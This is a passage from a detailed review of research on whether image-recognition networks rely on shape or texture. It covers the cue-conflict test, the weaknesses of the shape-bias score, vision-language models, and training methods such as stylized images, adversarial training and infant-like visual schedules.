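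The network, another ResNet-18, labelled all of these pictures correctly with almost complete confidence. Borji tested five people on them in a pilot with 260 judgments and a "cannot tell" option. He also used a second network, VGG-11, as a stand-in for people. For comparison, he made pictures with random noise of the same size as each optimised change. The table shows the accuracy of the people and VGG-11, in percent.

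| Size of change | People, optimised change | VGG-11, optimised change | People, random noise | VGG-11, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 93 | 85 | 93 |
| 2.5 | 88 | 97 | 81 | 54 |
| 5 | 63 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| 8 | 37 | 64 | 44 | 15 |
| 16 | 8 | 49 | 5 | 15 |

Except for unaltered pictures, each human figure for the optimised changes comes from only 12 to 19 judgments, so small differences mean little. But people clearly failed on the most altered pictures, choosing "cannot tell" for 83% of them. They failed equally on random noise of that size, so their failure needs no special explanation, but it is unusual that the network remained certain.

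VGG-11 was a poor substitute for people. It recognized about half of the most altered pictures, which people almost never recognized, and it did much worse than people on moderate random noise. Borji argues from VGG-11's scores that the optimised changes leave more recognizable structure than noise does, but there are too few human results to confirm this. For larger ImageNet photographs, he used CLIP instead of people, and it still recognized 33% of the most altered pictures.

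The network's confidence did not reveal that the pictures had been altered, but a detector that compared the network's internal activity with the activity produced by ordinary photographs flagged every altered picture. The network therefore gave the label "dog" to both a ruined picture and an ordinary photograph of a dog while representing the two differently. But when Borji's program also kept the internal activity close to normal, the detector caught none of the pictures, and the network still labelled at least 99% of them correctly.

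Borji also found that the texture statistics of the altered pictures soon bore no resemblance to those of the originals, while some of the edges survived. A vision transformer did worse on the altered pictures than a second CNN, although Borji had predicted the opposite because earlier studies had found that transformers rely more on shape than CNNs do. Relative to its accuracy on clean pictures, the transformer's accuracy was 8 to 11 percentage points lower than the second CNN's at every distance from 2.5 upwards.

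Borji concludes that a preference for texture doesn't explain the gap between people and models. But this comparison involved only models, and the transformer was a small one trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The second CNN may have had an advantage because the program had optimised the pictures for another CNN. The surviving edges may also have been too broken for people or models to use. The accuracy of a network trained only on edge drawings fell from 60% on the original pictures to about 10%, or chance, on the most altered ones.

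## Shape against texture: what the cue-conflict test measures

Networks may have trouble with sketches and silhouettes because they depend on texture, which such pictures leave out, or because the pictures are too different from their training photographs. To separate these explanations, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2018) combined the shape of one object with the texture of another in the same image.

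BagNets can't relate distant parts of an image, yet they classified ImageNet photographs surprisingly well. One that used patches nine pixels wide ranked the correct label in its top five for 70% of the photographs, compared with 93% for ResNet-50. This was surprising because many researchers at the time assumed that CNNs combine edges into parts, such as wheels and windows, and then parts into whole objects.

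### From missing texture to conflicting texture

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of the usual 16 categories. They turned these into greyscale pictures, black silhouettes and edge drawings. They also collected 48 texture images. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, while those for manufactured objects often showed many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. They kept only photographs and textures that all four of their networks classified correctly.

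People and networks recognized nearly all the photographs, greyscale pictures and textures. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and worse still on edge drawings. This fits a reliance on texture, but the networks' training on photographs also included few or no such pictures, whereas people have seen drawings since childhood.

Later results show that neural networks can overcome their difficulty with silhouettes. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, 34 of 45 models were more accurate than the original ten observers on 80 of the silhouettes. Fifteen of the 45 had an advantage because the researchers fitted a simple classifier to those models' responses to other silhouettes.

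To keep the images closer to photographs, Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which adjusts an image's pixels until a CNN's internal responses match two sources. The layout of the responses matches a photograph of an object, while their overall statistics, such as which features tend to occur together, match a texture image. The result might be an image of a cat with elephant skin.

The researchers made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category. Ten people saw the images under the usual brief viewing conditions. The researchers asked them to click on the category they saw and told them that "there is no right or wrong answer".

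Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet chose it 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

Geirhos and colleagues also gave biased instructions to two new groups of ten people. Those told to ignore texture answered almost exactly like the first group, and those told to ignore shape still favoured shape. In another experiment, 32 people saw silhouettes on a white background, each filled with the texture of a different object. They again favoured shape, but the networks favoured texture less strongly than before. So at least part of the networks' preference for texture depends on how the experimenter combines the cues.

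### What the score leaves out

Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the number of shape and texture answers together:

shape bias = *n*(shape) / (*n*(shape) + *n*(texture))

Suppose one model names the shape on 60 of the 1,200 conflict images, the texture on 15 and neither on the rest. Its shape bias is 60/75, or 0.80. Another model names the shape on 600 images and the texture on 400, for a shape bias of 0.60. The second model named the shape on ten times as many images but has the lower score, because the formula leaves out the 1,125 images on which the first model named neither cue.

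A model's shape bias can rise as the model gets worse. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, reduced the precision of the numbers inside several ResNets from 32 bits to as few as 2. The networks became less accurate on ordinary photographs, yet their shape bias increased. They also became worse at recognizing both images that showed only shape and images that showed only texture. A higher shape bias can therefore mean that a model has lost its ability to recognize textures faster than shapes.

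The score also depends on which answers a network can give. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat". If "rabbit" isn't among the allowed answers, the network gets credit for recognizing a cat. With all 1,000 ImageNet labels available, the CNNs they tested named the shape on an average of 4% of the conflict images and the texture on 21%. With restricted labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. Applying the formula to these averages gives a shape bias of 0.16 with all the labels and 0.40 with the restricted set. Restricting the labels makes the comparison with people fairer, because they couldn't answer "rabbit" either, but it also counts a network's weak preferences as full answers.

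The human figure of 96% has a different problem, because people may have had trouble recognizing the textures. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes or textures in a sample of the images, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two people. It was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. People had recognized nearly all the original texture images, so style transfer probably made the textures harder to identify. Someone who calls an elephant-skinned cat a cat may therefore care more about shape, or may not have recognized the elephant skin.

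To avoid such ambiguity, Kim and colleagues built a collection of 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories have distinctive shapes, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten have distinctive textures, such as strawberries and brain coral. For each image, a network scored 1 divided by the rank it gave the correct answer, so ranking it second earned 1/2. They averaged these scores separately for the shape and texture categories. Texture contributed 49% of ResNet-50's combined score, whereas the network's preference for texture on the cue-conflict images was 77%.

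ResNet-50 can thus recognize shape and texture about equally well when each appears clearly. A network that recognizes both cues may still classify by texture when they conflict, so this is consistent with the earlier result. The 49% also depends on the choice of categories. If the ten shape categories were easier than the ten texture categories, the same network would appear to use shape more.

### Why networks trained on ImageNet favour texture

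Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether CNNs find shape harder to learn than texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting cues, with shape as the correct label in some runs and texture in others. One set consisted of Navon figures, in which many copies of a small letter form a large one. Both letters come from the same alphabet, so neither is inherently easier to identify. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with less data and less training.

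If CNNs can learn shape this easily, something about ordinary ImageNet training must steer them towards texture. One cause is random cropping, a standard technique that shows the network a different part of a picture each time the picture is used. The crop can cover as little as 8% of the picture, which might leave a patch of a cat's fur but none of its outline. When Hermann and colleagues always used the centre of the picture instead, shape bias rose in all four networks they tested. ResNet-50's went from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

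Varying the appearance of the training images had a larger effect. Hermann and colleagues distorted the colours of some images, blurred some and added noise to some, and required every crop to cover at least 64% of the picture. With stronger distortion and longer training as well, ResNet-50's shape bias reached 62.2%. It named the shape on 38.3% of the conflict images, up from 11.7%, while its texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%. So it did become better at recognizing shapes in these images, and the higher score wasn't just a result of fewer texture answers. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 71.1%. (Geirhos and colleagues had already raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81% by training it on photographs with the styles of paintings.)

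Changes to the network's design mattered less. Hermann and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that replaced convolution with local attention, which weights nearby positions by their content. Its shape bias was 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50. CORnet-S, the network modelled on the primate visual system, scored 20.3%.

A network that labels images by their texture may still represent their shape. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify shape and texture from a network's internal activity. At AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified the shape in 77.9% of images and the texture in 65.6%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% and 80.9%. Shape became harder to identify in layers closer to the output. The conflict test therefore shows which cue determines the label, but it can't show that a network doesn't represent shape.

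### Removing one cue at a time

The cue that determines a network's answer when shape and texture conflict may not be the one its accuracy depends on most in ordinary photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) therefore measured reliance instead of preference, by weakening one cue and seeing how much accuracy fell. They also raised three objections to the original experiment.

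First, the texture images contained colour and shape as well as texture. An image of a boat with a "chair" texture also has the chairs' colours and recognizable pieces of their outlines, so a network that answers "chair" may be using local shape. The problem is greatest for the texture images of bottles and other manufactured objects, because they show many complete objects.

Second, style transfer puts the texture on the background as well as the object, which gives a network more places to find it. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports this objection. Removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as training them on stylized images did. This changed only the images and not the networks, as did blurring CLIP's input, which also raised its shape bias.

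Third, people answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to match shapes. Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with written category names in their experiment. But their images contained no conflicting cues, so the experiment didn't test whether the icons influenced the original result.

They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the squares, using a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw the pictures, again only briefly, and each person saw only one version of any picture.

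The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and some of the models kept.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
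| EfficientNet, a CNN | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The strongest support is ResNet-50's 28% on images whose small squares had been shuffled. Shuffling leaves textures such as fur and brickwork mostly intact, so a network that needed only texture should have done well. But it also adds straight edges where unrelated squares meet, and the standard ResNet-50 had not been trained on such pictures. Geirhos and colleagues had used cue conflict to try to avoid this problem of unfamiliar images.

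The choice of photographs may also have made the networks look less dependent on any single cue. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. These photographs probably contain more evidence than a network needs, so a network can lose some of it and still answer correctly.

The two studies may be describing the same behaviour in different terms. Suppose a network recognizes small, distinctive pieces of objects, such as the neck of a bottle, and makes little use of their arrangement. It would follow the texture in a conflict image, because style transfer spreads such pieces across the picture. In a picture 224 pixels wide, it would cope with shuffled squares about 75 pixels wide, which leave many of the pieces whole, but fail with squares about 37 pixels wide, which cut through them. The earlier finding that CNNs gain little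 from sketch features larger than about 47 pixels fits this account.

### How much damage is the same amount?

The losses from shuffling and smoothing are hard to compare because one operation may do more damage than the other. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to put both kinds of damage on a common scale in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*.

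They described each image by measuring patterns of fine and coarse detail in different parts of the picture, without using a neural network. From undamaged images, they found the combinations of these measurements that best separated the 16 categories. They then calculated *J*, the spread between the category averages divided by the spread of images within each category. Their damage index is

1 − *J*(damaged) / *J*(clean)

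The index is 0 if the categories remain as distinct as before, and 0.5 if the damage halves *J*.

Jiang and colleagues compared Gaussian blur, which weakens texture, with grid distortion, which warps the image. At similar values of the index, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. They conclude that these CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

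But besides matching the damage, Jiang and colleagues replaced the bilateral filter with blur, which removes more of an object's edges, and shuffling with a distortion that keeps neighbouring parts together. Both replacements favour their conclusion. Even in a preliminary comparison that didn't match the damage, four of the five CNNs did worse with blur than with distortion. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy with blur and 72% with distortion. The new operations may therefore explain much of the reversal.

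The index also measures how well simple image statistics separate the categories, which may not match the information a network or a person could use. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on the operations and measurements they chose. Neither study can remove one cue completely without affecting the other, because the edge of a small part can count as local shape in one study and as fine detail in the other.

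### Is the bias in the architecture?

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kayyam (2026) argues that CNNs do favour texture and that more training data won't fix this. Kayyam objects that suppression tests leave some of each cue behind, so a network may seem not to need texture while still using what remains of it. Burgert and colleagues' own measurements support this objection. At almost the same settings as in their experiment, the bilateral filter left about half of the fine detail they used to measure texture. The 80% that ResNet-50 kept therefore doesn't show how it would do without any texture.

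Kayyam trained small networks on images of simple shapes instead of photographs. Each image was 28 pixels wide and showed either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, in varying sizes and positions. Each shape always had the same texture during training, so a network could reach perfect accuracy using either cue alone. The tests kept these pairings, swapped them, or showed only one cue.

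Kayyam compared a CNN, a vision transformer, a multilayer perceptron (a simple network with no built-in preference for nearby pixels) and a "sparse" CNN in which fewer units could be active at once. All four were almost perfectly accurate when shape and texture agreed. When the two conflicted, the networks mostly classified images by texture, and they were more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone. The sparse CNN used shape more than the others did, but not on textured pictures of handwritten digits and clothing.

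Kayyam attributes the bias to convolutional filters, which each cover a small area, and to pooling, which combines the responses of neighbouring units and so discards the exact positions of parts. The experiment only weakly supports this explanation, because the multilayer perceptron has neither feature and also preferred texture. A simpler explanation is that stripes and dots were easier to tell apart than small squares and circles, so every network learned the easier cue first. In the texture-only test, texture also filled the entire picture, so the networks saw more of it than they had in training. Nobody tested people on these pictures.

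The experiment helps explain why Hermann and colleagues' networks learned shape so readily. Their training labels matched only one of the cues, so the networks had to use it. Kayyam's networks could use either cue, as networks trained on ordinary photographs usually can. A CNN may therefore be able to learn shape but still rely on texture whenever texture is enough to identify the object.

Training can change that preference. Burgert and colleagues tested two ResNet-50s with the same architecture. When small squares of the image were shuffled, the one with modern training kept 62% of its accuracy, compared with 28% for the standard one. Hermann and colleagues also more than tripled ResNet-50's shape bias without changing its architecture. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of Kayyam's claim.

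Kayyam replies that such training makes networks tolerate certain changes without teaching them to understand shape, and that the bias returns when the images change again. Burgert and colleagues concede that their own result is open to a related objection, because modern training often hides or mixes parts of pictures and may have prepared the network for shuffled squares. EfficientNet and some other CNNs did poorly, which suggests that architecture still matters, but they also differ from ResNet-50 in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

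The two sides are closer on local shape than their titles suggest. In the published abstract of *Position*, Kayyam attributes much of the evidence for shape bias to local fragments of objects rather than the relations between their parts. Burgert and colleagues likewise found that standard CNNs depend on local shape and lose relatively little accuracy when larger parts change places. But people also kept 97% of their accuracy with the larger squares, so naming an object from its rearranged parts doesn't show that an observer ignores how those parts normally fit together.

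### Vision-language models

Vision-language models usually choose shape more often than standard CNNs, but less often than people. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the original cue-conflict images to models including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. When the models had to choose from the 16 categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8% and averaged about 62%. When they wrote short descriptions instead, it averaged about 64%. CLIP scored about 60%. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the figures may not apply to current chatbots.

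Refusals also have no effect on shape bias, so the score can hide large differences between models. GPT-4V refused to answer on 131 of the 1,280 images, about ten times the refusal rate of any other model.

Most of these models pass an image through a vision network such as CLIP and give the result to a language model, which writes the answer. Gavrikov and colleagues argue that combining the two changes how the models use visual cues. But the effect on shape bias was small and inconsistent. When they compared each of 11 models with its own vision network, shape bias was significantly higher in two models, significantly lower in two and not significantly different in seven. The models' preference for shape thus seems to come largely from their vision networks.

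Learning from text may help a vision network use shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that networks guided by language during training classified cue-conflict images by shape more often than standard networks did. The images were made from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. CLIP also learned from text and has a higher shape bias than standard ImageNet networks, but its training images also differ from theirs in number and variety, so its higher bias isn't clear evidence for an effect of language.

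A model's instructions can also change which cue it reports. Gavrikov and colleagues had a language model search for prompts to push two vision-language models towards shape or texture. The shape bias of one, InternVL-Chat 1.1, ranged from 49% to 72% with little change in accuracy. The search used the same images as the test, so these extremes may not carry over to new images. But the model must have had access to both cues in at least some images, since a different prompt could change its answer.

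This was barely visible in the models' confidence. Gavrikov and colleagues could examine confidence in three models, which usually placed almost all of it on a single answer. In one of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most probable answers in only 17.7% of cases.

Instructions had a limited effect on people too. When Geirhos and colleagues asked people to name the texture and ignore the shape, their shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%, still higher than the average vision-language model's score with neutral instructions. People may have found the shape hard to ignore, or they may have named it because they couldn't identify the texture.

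## Training networks to rely on shape: what improves and what does not

If networks fail on degraded images because they rely on texture, training them to rely on shape should make them more accurate on those images, and perhaps make their errors more like people's. Researchers have tried this by changing the training images, the training method, and the network's design and size. Shape bias usually rose, but accuracy on degraded images sometimes improved and sometimes fell. Most studies didn't check whether the errors became more like people's.

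### Photographs repainted as paintings

A network can do well on ordinary ImageNet photographs by using texture alone. To remove that option, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet in their cue-conflict study. They used a style-transfer program to repaint each ImageNet photograph once, in the style of a painting picked at random from 79,434. A repainted lemur mostly keeps its outline, but its fur takes on the painting's colours and brushstrokes. Any style can appear on any category, so texture no longer predicts the label. They made the cue-conflict images with a different style-transfer method, so a network couldn't do well on that test just by learning the quirks of one method.

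Tests with BagNets confirmed that the repainting removed most local evidence. A BagNet using nine-pixel patches reached 70% top-five accuracy when the researchers trained and tested it on ordinary photographs, but only 10% when they used stylized ones. ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 93% to 79%.

Training on the stylized images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% but made the network much less accurate on ordinary photographs. Training on both sets of images recovered most of the lost accuracy, and a final round of training on ordinary photographs recovered the rest. The table gives the percentage of ordinary photographs that each network labelled correctly with its first choice. The other columns give errors on ImageNet-C, scaled by the benchmark's method. Lower errors are better.

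| Training images | Accuracy, ordinary photographs | Error, all 15 kinds of damage | Error, Gaussian noise | Error, defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 76.7 | 79.8 | 74.7 |
| Stylized | 60.2 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 88.8 |
| Both | 74.6 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 69.6 |
| Both, then ordinary | 76.7 | 73.8 | 75.9 | 71.7 |

Geirhos and colleagues also tested their networks on the distortions from their earlier experiments with people. The network trained only on stylized images beat the standard one on almost all of them, including noise, low contrast and eidolons, and often came close to human accuracy, though it had never trained on any of these distortions. The exception was blur, which the researchers suggest is because paintings contain a lot of fine detail and the network had come to depend on sharp edges. On ImageNet-C, its losses on blur, brightness and compression cancelled out its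 gains on noise.

The researchers concluded that relying on shape makes a network robust, because noise, rain and snow disturb textures more than shapes. But the network with the 81% shape bias was trained only on stylized images, and it did no better overall than the standard network on ImageNet-C. The network trained on both stylized and ordinary images improved on 13 of the 15 kinds of damage, but they didn't report its shape bias. It was also better at locating objects in pictures, while the network trained only on stylized images was not. These results don't show that shape bias caused the improvement.

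### Style or shape?

Stylized images make texture unreliable, but they also vary much more in appearance than ordinary photographs. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two effects by training networks on edge maps, black-and-white outlines that contain shape but no texture or variety of style.

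Each network was a small ResNet-18 trained on 20 ImageNet categories, first with one kind of altered image and then with a mixture of altered and ordinary ones. All of them reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so differences in general ability can't explain the results. The researchers counted how often each network classified 100 cue-conflict images by shape or by texture, and measured its accuracy on images with the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C. The shape-bias column below applies the usual formula to their counts.

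| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 0.22 | 64.7 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 0.94 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 0.75 | 62.0 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 0.90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 0.93 | 71.6 |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 0.63 | 79.0 |

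The network trained on edge maps named the shape four times as often as the ordinary network but was slightly less accurate on damaged images. The most robust network, trained on the blended images, named the shape less often than any other network trained on altered images. Adding styles to the edge maps raised accuracy on damaged images by almost ten points.

Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes a network robust and that the increase in shape bias is a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as those from paintings.

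They also say that edge maps increase shape bias more than stylized photographs do. This is true if shape bias means the number of shape answers in the table, but not if it is calculated with the usual formula, because the network trained on stylized photographs almost never named the texture. In two of the five network designs they tried, edge maps also produced fewer shape answers. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on this comparison. In all five designs, training on edge maps produced more shape answers than ordinary training but lower accuracy on damaged images. Combining edge maps with stylized photographs also produced more shape answers but lower accuracy than stylized photographs alone.

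The experiment shows that a preference for shape isn't enough to make a network robust, but shape could still help. Edge maps look very different from photographs, and noise can break up a thin outline as easily as it hides a texture such as fur. A network that had learned to use an object's coarse form might have done better.

Other evidence points to the variety of the training images. Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 benchmark study found that SimCLR networks did unusually well on noise, low contrast and images with only fine detail. These networks learn without labels, by matching differently cropped, recoloured and blurred copies of the same photograph. Ordinary classifiers trained with the same alterations did just as well, so the alterations were responsible, not the learning method. But the alterations didn't make the errors more human-like. The SimCLR version of ResNet-50 was more accurate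 than the standard one across the benchmark (60% against 56%), but its errors agreed less with people's (κ of 0.18 against 0.21).

### How little has to change

Mummadi and colleagues also increased a network's preference for shape without changing its filters. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which put the responses of each feature on a common scale, then multiply them by one learned number and add another. The researchers took a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only these numbers on stylized images. Its shape answers rose from 63 to 130 on 400 conflict images, and its texture answers fell from 39 to 13 on the 100 images where it could name the texture.

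The same method also worked on damaged images. Retraining on blurred images raised the network's accuracy on them from 43% to 77%, and retraining on images with speckle noise raised its accuracy on those from 61% to 83%. The network was tested on the same kind of damage it had trained on, so these gains don't show robustness to new kinds. The researchers used the retraining to find out what the network had already learned.

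They conclude that ordinary networks learn features for shape, and features that survive damage to the image, but give them little weight. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks can represent an object's shape even when they classify it by texture. The evidence isn't conclusive, because rescaling the features in one layer changes the input to every later layer, so the retrained network may also have computed some new combinations of features. But it shows that a network's answers can shift a long way from texture towards shape while its filters stay the same. A large difference in the evidence used to label images may therefore reflect only a small difference in the features the network has learned.

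### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a program searches for the change to each training image that most increases the network's error, while keeping the size of the change within a set limit, ε. The network then trains on the altered image. This method pushes networks to rely more on shape, possibly because small changes can erase faint texture more easily than they can erase a large outline.

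The 2021 benchmark included five ResNet-50s with adversarial training strengths (ε) ranging from 0, meaning none, to 5. Shape bias rose with each increase in ε and ended up higher than in nearly all the other models. Accuracy on degraded images barely changed at first, but at the highest setting it was 50.1%, down from 54.5% without adversarial training. Rotating an image by 90 degrees lowered accuracy by 50%. The training helped the networks resist tiny changes chosen to do the most harm, but made them worse at handling the large, untargeted changes that people cope with easily.

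With adversarial training, the networks' errors nevertheless became somewhat more human-like. Their κ with people rose from 0.18 to 0.24, a small gain in κ next to the 0.43 between people. Closer accuracy doesn't explain the rise, since the average squared difference between the networks' accuracy and people's was 0.086 without adversarial training and 0.087 at the highest setting. The networks failed more often, but more of their failures were on images that people also found hard.

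A higher shape bias doesn't always make a network's errors more human-like. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports the results of fine-tuning a ResNet and a vision transformer on images altered in a way known to increase shape bias. Shape bias rose in both networks, but the ResNet's error consistency with people fell, which surprised the researchers, and the transformer's didn't change significantly.

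### Starting with an infant's eyesight

Newborns see a blurred, faint and almost colourless world, and their vision takes years to mature. Some developmental scientists think this slow start helps the brain learn to use the overall arrangement of things before it can see their details. As evidence, they point to children born with cataracts, who can have lasting trouble with the arrangement of facial features even after surgery.

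Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, turned decades of measurements of children's eyesight into a training schedule that simulates visual development from birth to age 25. During training, the simulated age increases and the images improve in three ways.

Blur stands in for poor acuity. For a picture *w* pixels wide and an acuity of *x*, where 20/20 vision is 1, the blur has a standard deviation of

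σ = (4*w* / 100) × (20/600) / *x*

A newborn with 20/600 vision therefore gets a blur of about 9 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide, and a child with 20/60 vision gets about 0.9.

To simulate poor contrast sensitivity, the program splits the picture into striped patterns of different spatial frequencies and deletes those that are too weak. It deletes every pattern whose power is below

*T* = *P*β(1 − *C*) / max(*t*/λ, 1)

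Here *P* is the power of the strongest pattern, *t* is the child's age in months and *C* is contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant β sets how strict the filter is at the start, and λ sets how quickly it relaxes. In the main version β is 0.0001, so if *C* is close to 0 at birth, the filter keeps only patterns with at least about a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power.

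The program also mixes each picture with a greyscale copy and increases the share of colour with age.

The researchers trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, and always tested them on sharp, full-colour pictures. Standard training gave a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. They tried three versions of the schedule. The mildest raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. The middle one reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost about four points of accuracy, and the one that favoured shape most reached 0.90. These figures are medians over the 16 shape categories, so they aren't exactly comparable to scores that pool all the images. The effect is large and also appeared with two other photograph collections and eight other network designs, including vision transformers.

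Lu and colleagues then tested which parts of the schedule mattered. The contrast filter alone produced a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.85 for all three changes together. Blur alone produced 0.41, and blur with reduced colour produced 0.44. The researchers conclude that contrast sensitivity matters more than acuity, which earlier work had emphasised.

The difference between the two filters may be smaller than this suggests. Fine patterns in photographs are usually weaker than coarse ones, so a filter that deletes weak patterns also removes a lot of fine detail. Contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than acuity, so the contrast filter affected more of the training. A fair comparison would remove the same amount of detail for the same length of time. The results for each combination also come from only one trained network.

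The schedule also made networks more robust. Under severe noise, blur and bad weather, the middle version was about twice as accurate as the standard network, and under some kinds of damage to image quality it was three to four times as accurate. It did better than adversarially trained networks on most kinds of ordinary damage. Versions with a higher shape bias were usually more robust, which was not true of Mummadi and colleagues' networks. But training on filtered pictures also teaches a network to recognize objects from less detail, which would help with damaged images whether or not the network relied on shape.

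Lu and colleagues tested the network and people on blurred pictures of objects and faces, and accuracy fell at about the same rate for both. They didn't test whether the network and people failed on the same pictures.

They also tested whether the networks could find large shapes hidden in scenes, such as a guitar formed by the buildings of a village. The version with the highest shape bias identified the hidden shape in 36% of pictures, compared with 9% for the standard network. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized photographs identified it in 14%, although such networks score well on the cue-conflict test.

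### Does the order matter?

If early poor vision teaches a network something lasting, blurred pictures should help more at the start of training than scattered throughout it. Yoshihara and colleagues' results had suggested the opposite. Lu and colleagues tested the effect of order by training one network on the same filtered pictures with the simulated ages shuffled. From a simulated age of about 20 months onwards, its shape bias was clearly lower than that of a network trained with the ages in order.

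Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, tested the order more thoroughly with a schedule they call CATDiet, for colour, acuity and time. Their networks learned without labels from videos that circle single objects. Over 30 passes through the training data, colour rose from about a quarter of its normal strength to nearly full strength, and blur fell from a standard deviation of 4 pixels to none. The training also encouraged each network to respond similarly to neighbouring frames, since these usually show the same object from a slightly different angle. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each network's responses.

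With the colour schedule alone, the error on damaged images was 84.8. It was 87.3 with the stages shuffled, 90.8 with full colour throughout and 94.1 with the order reversed. The reversed order is a poor control because training ends on nearly grey pictures, while the test uses colour ones. Shuffling is a fairer comparison, and the natural order beat it by only 2.5 points. The full schedule did much better than any of its parts, with an error of 72.0, and its advantage over shuffling was larger than the colour schedule's.

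The disagreement with Yoshihara and colleagues may arise partly because the studies changed different things during training. Yoshihara and colleagues varied only blur, which did little for shape bias in Lu and colleagues' experiments too. They also trained their networks with labels, unlike Cai and colleagues. Nobody has yet compared the schedules with everything else equal.

Cai and colleagues also trained networks on video from a camera on a young child's head, using CATDiet for the first 30% of training and standard training with neighbouring frames for the rest. They tested four combinations of network design and learning method, and all four made fewer errors on damaged video frames than their standard versions, by 3.6 to 11.4 points.

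The evidence that these networks relied more on shape is weaker. Their shape score rose by 9.3 points in one combination, by 4 to 5 points in two others and hardly at all in the fourth. The score covers only three categories. It divides a network's shape answers by the number of images on which any of the compared networks named the shape or the texture, which differs from the usual measure of shape bias. Accuracy on silhouettes rose in only one combination, stayed the same in two and fell from 54% to 41% in the other, although the researchers write that the preference for shape was even more pronounced on these images.

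### Changing the design or the size

Changes to a network's design can also make it draw on larger parts of an image. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) altered a trained CNN's pooling step, which keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. They spaced out the positions being compared so that each neighbourhood covered a wider area, and retrained only the last layer. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on silhouettes and 1.7 on traffic signs, but fell by 0.9 on sketches and 12.8 on dog breeds. Sawada and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards shape, but they didn't test the network on cue-conflict images. The altered pooling could also have reduced accuracy on dog breeds by disrupting features the network needed.

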